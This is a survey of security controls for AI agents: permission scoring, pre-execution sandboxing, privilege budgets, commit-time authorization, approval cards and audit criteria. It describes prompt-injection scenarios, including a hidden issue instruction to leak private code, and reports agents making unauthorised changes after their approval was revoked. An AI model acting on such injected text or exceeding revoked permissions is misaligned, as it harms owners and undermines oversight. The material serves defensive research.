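A tool called Ajar measures something different, the unneeded actions that a defence would allow if an agent ever tried them. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo and asked each defence about calls the task didn't require, such as paying a stranger. They weighted each call from 1, for reading the user's own data, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score is

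open privilege = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls

Auto mode scored 0.30, only a little tighter than a simple rule that allowed the right tools with any arguments, which scored 0.36. Four other systems, including Progent, scored 0.08 to 0.13. But auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls that should have been allowed for a task, while the others refused 5% to 40% of them. Auto mode lowered the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points.

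The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which aims to stop dangerous actions, not to limit each task to the permissions it needs. The researchers also presented each call without the steps that would normally come before it. They inserted the calls through the agent's system prompt because auto mode allowed all of them when the same instruction came from the user. Auto mode should allow calls that a real user asks for, but if a company pastes customers' emails into the user's message, the classifier could treat an attacker's instructions as the user's consent.

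### Running a command before approving it

A classifier that reads only the text of a command, like a person looking at "python3 setup.py", has difficulty telling what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

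The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. In Claude Code with auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, that share fell to 6.9%, and the share of harmless twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both versions used GPT-5.6 Luna as the approving model, so the test compares two designs and doesn't measure the classifier that Anthropic's customers get.

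The main benefit of showing the approver a command's real effects was fewer false alarms. In Caper's own test program, an approver that saw those effects blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, while one that only predicted them from the command and its files blocked 61.8%. The predicting approver let harm through in fewer of the dangerous tasks, 3.9% compared with 7.8%.

Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed. It works only where a snapshot can undo everything, which rules out sending an email or paying a supplier. A malicious program could also detect the test environment and behave well until the real run.

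### Asking less often

A designer can reduce the number of decisions by having the system ask about several actions at once, ask only about irreversible actions, or automatically approve everything inside the envelope.

*Batch approval* presents related actions as one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one research system that bundles actions and another that asks the user to approve an abstract plan. The commercial coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when the code is ready to merge. The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people engage with decisions of this size. But they may miss one harmful action among twenty good ones, so a batch should contain similar actions and make any unusual one stand out.

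*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting one approval cover every later call that carries out the same decision, within its limits. Those limits have to apply to all the agents on a task combined. Otherwise, if a user approves buying one item, two agents could each buy one. The paper also recommends first authorising only enough access to investigate, then asking for the rest once the agent has a plan.

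Asking only about irreversible actions focuses the user's attention where a mistake would do the most harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a scientific computing platform where agents can read and edit freely within the user's project but need confirmation every time they submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. A short delay can let the user stop some actions that would otherwise be irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests notifying the user and allowing perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, which would work well for an email if someone is watching.

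Actions that are acceptable individually can together create too much risk. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a group of purchasing agents whose individual checks approve every purchase. Together, the agents exceed the company's risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by 48 with a thousand agents. The paper proposes keeping a shared total of the loss that would remain from each action after any recovery, and refusing or escalating the next action if it would push the total past the limit.

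Automatic approval inside an envelope causes the least delay but depends most on how well the envelope's limits are set. It also requires people to commit in advance to what they will allow, which they may be reluctant to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

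| Measure | Approve every action | Model decides or asks | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Part of the gap is because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those requests, which left the more permissive people to answer. That can't explain all of it, since "never" was rare outside the private-data category. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

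The second group's result is probably more useful to a designer. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, and people still approved 46.1% of them. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, and none of the actions was catastrophic. But referring every doubtful action to a person gives limited protection if people approve nearly half of them.

This evidence favours using fixed rules for whatever they can check, because fatigue and hidden text don't affect them. In the shop, the issuer can check a small refund against the order without consulting anyone. Shell commands vary too much for fixed rules, so a model that sees their effects is a better first reviewer than a person reading prompts all day. People should make the few decisions that are both serious and hard to check, such as whether to allow a deployment to production. A company could test whether these reviewers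 are still paying attention by occasionally planting a known error, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

### A price for holding authority

Automatic approval has a further drawback, which is that nothing discourages an agent from requesting everything in its envelope and keeping it for as long as possible. In *elastic least privilege*, a proposal that nobody has yet tested on agents, Parkinson and colleagues put a price on each permission above the baseline. The agent pays by the minute from a limited budget, and the price rises as its permissions become more dangerous:

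cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over the permissions the agent holds above its baseline. Each has a power w, for which the researchers suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a combination that the ceiling forbids:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, the combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. A session with one of these properties has s = 1.5, and one with two has s = 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, so it never calculates the price, which would be infinite. Since s applies to everything the agent holds, a permission that adds another of these properties also raises the price of the permissions the agent already has.

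The factor h rises with repeated requests:

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−age/T)

The sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and age is the time since a given request. With the example's values of λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, a request made immediately after another has h = 1.25. The effect of the earlier request then halves every 30 minutes.

Every permission also has a maximum lease of L/w. If L is 60 minutes, the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for just under 7 minutes. If it gives up a permission early, the charge stops immediately.

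In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Between empty and full, it changes at the rate

change per minute = refill rate − cost per minute

If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every permission above the baseline. The issuer grants a new permission only if the budget could cover the new total charge for ten minutes without refilling. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who can add credit only for the requested permissions. The agent sees how much credit each option would use before it chooses, how much any unused permission is using, and why a request was refused.

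### Fixing the build for 93 units

In the example, the coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline permissions let it read public issues, which are untrusted, so the session starts with one of the three properties. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

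A careful agent first reads for six minutes to find the fault. It then requests write access, which costs slightly more because of the earlier request, and the total comes to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, it has pushed the fix and gives up both permissions:

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 ≈ 93 units

Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would cost

20 × 12 = 240 units

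Most of the reduction comes from releasing the permissions early. An agent that requested both at the start but released them after the same 12 minutes would accumulate 144 units. Early release therefore removes 96 units, and waiting to request write access removes another 51.

### What stops the leak

Later, the same agent summarises issues in a different public repository, and one issue contains a hidden instruction to collect and publish the user's private code.

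| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | The agent gets read access to one private repository, at 3.5 units a minute, and requests another every minute |
| 96 | It asks to open a public pull request, and the ceiling refuses |
| 99 | It holds eight private repositories, at 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth, so the request goes to the owner, and 21 more join it |
| 110 | The budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight |
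| 125 | It asks again to open a pull request, and the ceiling refuses |

The ceiling stops the leak because, by minute 96, the session has read untrusted text and private code, and a public pull request would complete the forbidden combination. The second refusal comes even though the agent has already lost its access, because the ceiling counts all the access the session has ever held.

The budget only limits how much the agent can read. Exposing eight private repositories is still serious, and an agent can copy a lot of code in the 11 to 18 minutes it has access to each one. If someone had failed to label an image-loading tool as an outside channel, the code could have leaked with most of the budget unused. The budget does make an attack much easier for the owner to recognise, because they get a single request for 22 private repositories during what should be an issue summary, instead of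 22 separate prompts.

### How much exposure the budget allows

Whatever the model does, the budget limits the amount of authority an agent can hold over time. If e is the total power it holds above the baseline, then over any interval

∫ e dt ≤ starting budget + refill rate × length of interval + credit added by the owner

This holds because s and h are never below 1, so each minute uses at least e, and the agent can't use more than the budget contains. With a full budget, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, which would be enough to hold fifteen read permissions for the whole hour.

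The attack above used much less than its limit. Holding eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes comes to about 116, and the limit over the attack's 18 minutes was 690. The difference comes from the higher rates for risky combinations and repeated requests.

The guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer;
- the baseline doesn't already break the ceiling;
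- the labels for untrusted input, sensitive data and outside channels are correct;
- credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them within a known time.

Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding, because a tool may keep a token that the issuer has no record of. Revocation delays also add some exposure beyond the limit. The limit applies to authority rather than harm, so an agent could delete a database in seconds and use almost none of the budget.

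### Risk budgets before AI agents

The idea of giving users a budget for risky access is more than twenty years old. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents. JASON's unit of risk, as quoted by Parkinson and colleagues, was one day's access to one electronic document by an average person with Secret clearance. A 2008 proposal let employees buy and sell such tokens, and a 2010 scheme punished users who exhausted their budgets.

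*Budget-aware role-based access control*, from 2012 and 2013, came closest to the new proposal. Users paid for permissions from a budget that expired at the end of each round, and extra access cost more. Its designers worried that users would find the constant decisions tiring and might spend any leftover budget just before it expired. The designers also found it hard to set a price for every task.

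Some of these problems are smaller for agents. A model can compare prices at every step without tiring, and a budget that refills continuously has no end date to prompt a rush to spend what is left. But the older schemes relied on people wanting to save their budgets, partly because heavy spending could bring an audit. Agents don't fear audits, so the issuer has to enforce the limit. Nobody knows yet whether agents would respond to the prices.

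### Arbitrary prices and blocked work

The prices are also arbitrary, since nothing makes writing exactly three times as powerful as reading. Parkinson and colleagues reply that the guarantees hold for any positive prices, and that the order matters more than the amounts. This defends the limit on exposure better than it defends the guidance to agents, because an agent that minimises the total price will choose the wrong permissions if the prices are badly wrong. The researchers suggest replaying recorded tasks to find prices at which normal work rarely has to be referred to the owner and attacks exhaust the budget early.

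An attacker could also use up the budget, leaving the agent unable to do its real work. The researchers class this as a loss of availability rather than a safety failure, but the difference might not matter much for an agent that keeps a hospital's systems running. Even without an attacker, if an agent repeats a request five times during an outage, the sixth request would use more than twice the normal amount of the budget.

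The ceiling can also block legitimate work, as in the earlier example of moving private code into a public repository. A larger budget wouldn't help, because the ceiling forbids that combination whatever the budget. When only the budget blocks the work, the owner can add credit, but an agent working at night would have to wait for the owner.

Showing prices to agents creates a risk, because a hijacked agent can use high prices to identify which repositories contain sensitive data. The researchers suggest showing rough price bands instead of exact prices. They also outline an experiment that would compare agents given no prices, a written instruction to use less privilege, visible prices alone, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices had no effect until the issuer enforced the budget, a company could hide them from the model and lose little.

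## Is the permission still valid when the action takes effect?

An agent may carry out an action seconds or hours after a person, a model or a fixed rule approves it. In the meantime, the owner may withdraw the approval, or the thing it covered may change. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps in a different file before the program opens it.

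Agents widen the gap because a language model takes time to decide what to do with what it has read. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo. In 56 of them, one step relies on something that an earlier step read and that could have changed since, such as a calendar entry. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage such plans lowered the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. Merging two dependent tool calls into one worked better, cutting the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in a test with Slack tools.

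*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in ten open-source browser agents. For example, a user may tell an agent to buy something only below a certain price. If the price rises while the model is deciding, the button it is about to click still looks the same. The paper's fix checks the page for changes just before the click, which shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Closing the gap entirely requires the service that makes the change to check the permission and make the change in one indivisible operation.

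### Three ways for an approval to fail

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a ticketing system to distinguish three failures. Suppose an agent has approval to change the status of support ticket 42, which is at version 7. The version number rises with every edit.

- *Revoked approval.* The owner withdraws the approval after the agent has checked it. The ticket is still at version 7, so a service that only confirms that the ticket hasn't changed will accept the update.
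- *Wrong target.* The agent uses its approval for ticket 42 to update ticket 99. The approval is still live and neither ticket has changed, but the approval never covered ticket 99.
- *Mixed approvals.* Approval 3 covers the ticket at version 7. Someone edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for that version but then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A service that separately looks for a live approval and for a record matching the current version will find both, although no live approval covers the ticket at version 8.

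Short leases and fast revocation reduce the danger from a revoked approval, but they do little about an approval for the wrong ticket or a mixture of two approvals.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires at least one complete justification to hold for the exact change when it becomes permanent. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What it establishes | Example |
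|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and names this exact change | Approval 3 allows a new status for ticket 42 |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are complete | A required review has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved change | The target, operation and content are the same |
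| Eligibility | The agent's route to the change is still open | Nobody has cancelled the sub-agent's work |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It can leave out the other parts where they don't matter. The rule is then

authorised = there is one justification for which every required part holds

This is stricter than finding some valid evidence for each part. The service enforces it by checking that each piece of evidence carries the identifier of the same justification. In the mixed case, the live grant carries approval 3's identifier and the record of version 8 carries approval 4's, so the service rejects the combination.

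The rule can also help the agent. If the owner revokes one approval but another still covers the same change, the change goes ahead.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, collects signed evidence from whoever is responsible for each fact and selects a complete justification. The service then checks the authority again as it makes the change. The agent can pass along identifiers, but it can't create or alter the evidence.

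### When approvals and data have different owners

A ticket service can lock its own records while it checks them, but not those of a separate approval service. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a *reservation*, a short-lived grant for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The approval service issues the reservation after checking the justification. The ticket service uses it up in the same operation that changes the ticket, so nobody can reuse it.

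The drawback is that revoking the original approval doesn't cancel a reservation the approval service has already issued. If the two services' clocks are each within ε of a common time, then

longest time from issue to use = life of the reservation + 2ε

With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, revocation can take up to 1.002 seconds to work. A company that needs it to work immediately must make reservations cancellable or have the two services coordinate each change.

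### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws the vendors have fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, Cursor showed users a command to approve but hid some of its arguments. In the other 5, an approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed, as when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved running it.

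Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common these flaws are across agent products. None involves mixed approvals, which appear only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. Most of the documented failures did not require anything to change between approval and execution, so a designer should compare each request with its approval even when the agent acts immediately.

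### Whether agents notice a revocation

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model finished the task with an unauthorised change when the service had no protection.

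| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests.

The high figures without a signal are partly unavoidable, because in most of those runs the agent had no way to discover the change. But in 14 of each model's 36 runs, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools. The four models with complete results still each made 8 to 13 unauthorised changes in those 14 runs.

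Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but Qwen often sent its change before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in more than half of its runs. Sending notices is therefore worthwhile, but an owner can always revoke an approval after the agent last checks.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Every model except Qwen made the unauthorised change in all its runs. The benchmark's scorer gave these runs full marks because it checks only the final database state.

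### Refusing the change at the service

In another experiment, agents running in OpenHands fixed two old software bugs, tested the code and published it. In some runs, the owner revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only that the code and its destination were as expected, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without permission in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests each time.

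With commit-time authorization, none of the revoked publications went through, and all 12 authorized ones did. After 11 of the 12 silent revocations, the agents published to a staging server, which is for testing software before release. They had separate permission to do this, and their instructions named it as the fallback. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

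LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has an approval step that pauses the agent until a person responds, then executes the approved call without checking whether anything has changed. Santos-Grueiro ran 25 trials in which the owner was due to change something during the pause, and 23 got as far as the change. All 28 of the agents' writes took effect even though they were no longer authorized. In matching trials, CommitGate refused all 28. A more careful model would have made no difference, because the model had no turn between the change and the execution. In a broader test of 131 attempted writes, the protected system allowed all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

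CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, compared with a simpler program enforcing the same rules, and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Both programs used reservations, so the comparison doesn't measure the time reservations add. In one run on a desktop computer, issuing a reservation typically took 26 to 30 milliseconds. This delay would rarely matter for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose each action.

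### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify several properties of a simplified model of the system:

- CommitGate never selects a mixture of justifications.
- Every change has a valid justification at the moment it takes effect.
- A reservation allows only the exact change it names, and only once.
- Every accepted change has a live approval that the owner gave for the current version.

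The property about current versions depends on honest issuers that never reuse an identifier, and on a policy that requires a premise. The proof that every change is valid assumes that no change can bypass the service, and that the check and the change happen as one indivisible step. The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy leaves out, because the service can't check them.

The proofs don't cover the Python programs that implement the design, or recovery from a crash. The two prototypes with separate approval and ticket services don't meet the conditions for the guarantee about current versions. One of them takes the version number from what the agent observed instead of from the approval's record.

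### Facts the policy leaves out

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested a similar check and found that its reliability depended on which facts the policy covered. When the policy covered every fact that changed, the system carried out none of the 4,403 invalid actions and all 5,899 valid ones. It let through 25% of 2,560 attacks designed by other researchers, because those exploited facts its policy didn't cover. Shu's reimplementation of CommitGate, a rival design, let through 44.5%, although Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and service from the original.

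The attacks came from *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system for preserving security information as it passes between an agent's controls. The system stopped every attack in its own test set, but when Santos-Grueiro ran it on the ticket example, it used a permit for version 7 to change version 8. Because a perfect score on a system's own test set may not carry over to a deployment, a designer choosing between such systems should list the facts that matter in the deployment and test each one.

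### Showing the approver exactly what will run

Matching an action to its approval helps only if the approver knew what they were approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, some products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. In others, the agent writes the description that the approver reads, so a hijacked agent can describe a harmless action and carry out a different one.

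Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, borrow a rule from European payment law, under which the code that approves a payment works only for the amount and payee shown to the payer. Their system applies this to tool calls:

1. A gateway outside the agent's reach receives the call and stores it in a standard form.
2. The gateway builds an approval card from the stored call, listing every recipient and value. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
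3. The user's phone signs a digital fingerprint of the call.
4. The gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

In one test, the user asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text where a real report should have been. Excluding those refusals, they refused about 2% of harmless requests.

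The study included no human approvers. A simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote let 54% of attacks through even with the card, and 5% once the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The language models didn't need this change, but a designer who expects hurried people to use the card should consider leaving the explanation out. A separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's own machine, but the tests never compromised that machine's display, and protection against a compromised display is the main reason to use a phone.

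The card also has limits. Even with caps on the number of requests, a simulated person gave in to a flood of them 45% to 60% of the time. The card cannot stop an action that the policy allows without approval.

Existing frameworks often don't stop someone from changing a call after it has been approved and before it runs. Kodathala and colleagues could test eight approval mechanisms for this weakness, and four of them had it.

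*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) applies the same idea to browser agents. The card shows the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit. It appears in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't alter it. The browser checks the action again as it sends it. On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, the share of attacks that succeeded fell to zero, from 68% to 100% depending on the model. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks.

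An approver who approves each exact action can still miss what the actions achieve together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the approver the combined consequence of the next action and the earlier ones, based on a trusted record of where the data came from.

### Using one approval twice

Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent assumes the transfer failed and asks for another token. If the issuer tracks only which tokens the agent has used, it will issue a new one, and the bank will send another $500.

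*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) measured how often agents send an equivalent request again when the outcome of the first is unclear. The agents did so in 39.8% of 10,152 such runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 46% after a timeout. Every run simulated a fault, so these rates don't apply to ordinary calls.

The solution is to keep a permanent record of each approval, including the exact action and how many times the agent may perform it. A new token for the same approval then draws on the same allowance. The service must also recognise a retry by its identifier and return the earlier result. Otherwise, a crash between the transfer and the confirmation could still cause a duplicate. In tests with a service that did this, Xu and colleagues found no duplicate transfers or other duplicate effects. Keeping the record added about a millisecond per action.

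Assuming that a request failed can be just as dangerous. An email provider might delay a message for several minutes, then deliver both the original and a replacement that the agent got permission to send in the meantime. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) prevents this by keeping the original permission reserved until the outcome is clear. The system allows one replacement only if the provider confirms that nothing happened and agrees to reject the original request if it arrives late. It produced no duplicates in 40 such replacements with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend.

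### When a refusal leaves work unfinished

These protections need support from the services that carry out the changes. If a provider can't confirm what happened to a request, AID-Guard leaves it unresolved and allows neither a retry nor a replacement, so someone has to investigate. A company can add the necessary checks to its own ticketing system but may be unable to add them to an outside supplier's.

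Policies can also be too strict. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, each approval applied to one version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read blocked otherwise valid updates. When an agent submitted two approved updates together, the first changed the version number, so the second was refused. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded. Tying an approval only to the facts it depends on avoids many of these refusals. In a small test, that approach allowed all nine harmless changes, while counters covering the whole service blocked all nine.

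Requiring approval for every exact action can also keep agents from finishing harmless tasks. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the strictest setting lowered the completion rate for these tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. In a separate test, a looser setting let agents complete 9 or 10 more harmless tasks, and the researchers saw no unsafe action in any of its 864 runs.

Agents vary in how well they recover from a refusal. In 42 of each model's 108 protected runs with a change in Santos-Grueiro's service tasks, the agent still had a legitimate way to continue, such as reading the new version and trying again. The models found it in 9 to 30 of those runs. Explaining the refusal can help. On 100 tasks with attacks, Xu and colleagues increased the number of tasks agents completed safely from 9 to 37 by returning a structured reason, and to 55 by also having the agent replan using that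 reason. If the agent needs a person's approval to continue, the system can ask for only the missing part, as Wang and colleagues do when a user changes an instruction. Asking people to renew everything would add to approval fatigue, and Surapani and colleagues warn that it encourages them to grant broad standing approvals instead.

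## How does an auditor test the design and its enforcement?

An auditor compares a system with criteria set in advance. For agents' permissions, the available criteria range from rules that bind US federal agencies to guidance the US government has only proposed.

### Criteria an auditor can use

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the most established text, and it inspired Boundary-Bench's strictest policy. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, allows users and the processes acting for them, which include agents, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Optional additions to the control require an organisation to review privileges regularly, log the use of powerful functions, and stop software from running with more privilege than the person who started it. A related control covers privileges that change while a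 system runs. NIST gives the example of revoking a privilege without waiting for the user to start a new session.

NIST leaves blanks in many of these controls for the organisation to fill in, including how often to review privileges and which software the limit on running programs applies to. A company could satisfy the wording by reviewing its agents' privileges every month or every three years. The auditor therefore has to obtain the company's values first and judge whether they are reasonable.

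US federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, and they pass this duty on to the people and companies that work for them. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standard* (2023) follows the catalogue's order and binds employees, contractors and outside service providers. Other companies can adopt the catalogue voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it.

NIST also plans overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, and it includes an outline only for predictive AI. Auditors may find the project under its old name, "COSAiS", which NIST changed in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

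AIUC-1 is a voluntary, private certification standard for AI agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a requirement for safeguards that keep agents within their intended scope and authorised privileges. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes seven data requirements that are mandatory for certification, one of which limits agents to collecting only the data they need. According to a vendor's guide, CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, an April update added verifiable agent identities and just-in-time style access controls.

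According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team helps a company seeking certification close gaps, then tests the system against attacks, including ones that aim for unsafe tool calls. An independent audit of the evidence follows. AIUC therefore helps with the repairs and also runs the technical tests. In its catalogue, NIST advises against a similar overlap inside a company, where the staff who administer access control shouldn't also administer the audit functions. A customer relying on the certificate should ask to see the test cases.

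The nonprofit OWASP (2025) publishes a voluntary list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, including tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege. The list is a good source of test cases, but it doesn't define what a system must do to pass.

The auditor and the company still have to decide what would count as a failure. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends agreeing on the decision rule before anyone examines the evidence. In the online shop, "the agent has least privilege" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test "no refund can go to an account other than the one that paid."

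### Tracing each grant to a need

The auditor begins with the designer's capability requirements and a list of every permission the agent holds or can obtain. The second list should come from the issuer and the services themselves, because a design document may describe an earlier version of the agent. Comparing the lists in both directions gives

unexplained permissions = permissions available − permissions required

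missing permissions = permissions required − permissions available

The first set will rarely be empty, because scopes seldom match a task exactly. An extra operation is acceptable if the designer compared the sufficient grants and recorded why the chosen one was best. It is harder to accept a permission that someone added during an outage and forgot to remove.

In Zhao's hypothetical example, a document agent's task involves one outside lawyer, but its email tool can write to any domain. An auditor can tell from the configuration alone that the permission is too wide, but not whether the agent ever wrote to anyone else.

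If every permission has a matching requirement, the design is consistent, but the requirements may still be wrong. A designer who wants a permission can write a requirement to justify it, so the auditor should pick some requirements and ask for the tickets or cases behind them.

A company with thousands of agents might want software to find unneeded permissions. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,187 configurations from six sources. One method, a scanner that combines five keyword rules based on OWASP's guidance, found 91% of the unneeded permissions. Its F1 score over all the configurations was 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission. These figures imply that about 51% of the scanner's flags were correct, compared with 43% when flagging everything.

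The results varied widely by source, as Zhao found on rerunning the test.

| Source | Which permissions count as unneeded | F1, flag everything | F1, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents | Those that two language models both judged unneeded | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n, a library of workflow templates | The same | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | The same | 0.654 | 0.644 |
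| InjecAgent, the prompt injection benchmark | Every tool except the user's | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent, a coding agent | Those the agent didn't use in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | Those the researchers added | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The scanner's best score, on the InjecAgent configurations, is its least informative. The needed tool always comes first in those configurations, so a rule that flags every tool after the first scores a perfect 1.000 without using the tools' names. The SWE-agent labels are doubtful because each rests on a single run. The CrewAI and n8n results are better evidence that the scanner works, although the two labelling models agreed least on those sources.

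A separate language model did somewhat better than the scanner, with an F1 of 0.695 against 0.648 on the 1,182 configurations that both assessed. Zhao and colleagues kept this model apart from the two that produced the labels so that it wouldn't be tested against its own output. The same problem would arise if a company used one model both to write its permission policies and to audit them. At these scores, either method could help decide which configurations a person reads first, but neither is accurate enough to pass or fail an agent.

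### Finding out what the agent can really reach

To work out the agent's effective authority, the auditor also has to include what it can do over the network without a credential:

effective authority = own credentials ∪ tools' credentials ∪ open network access ∪ other agents

NIST's control on running software addresses the risk that a program with more privilege than its user will let the user gain privileges that nobody assigned to them. An agent can gain privileges in the same way if its tool's credentials carry more privilege than the agent has.

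Here is what an auditor might find in the shop.

| Route | Declared limit | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Order tool | The open case's customer | The tool's database account can read every customer's orders |
| Refund tool | One order and one amount | The same |
| Network | The shop's own systems | Any web address |
| Refund agent | Accepts a case number only | The same |

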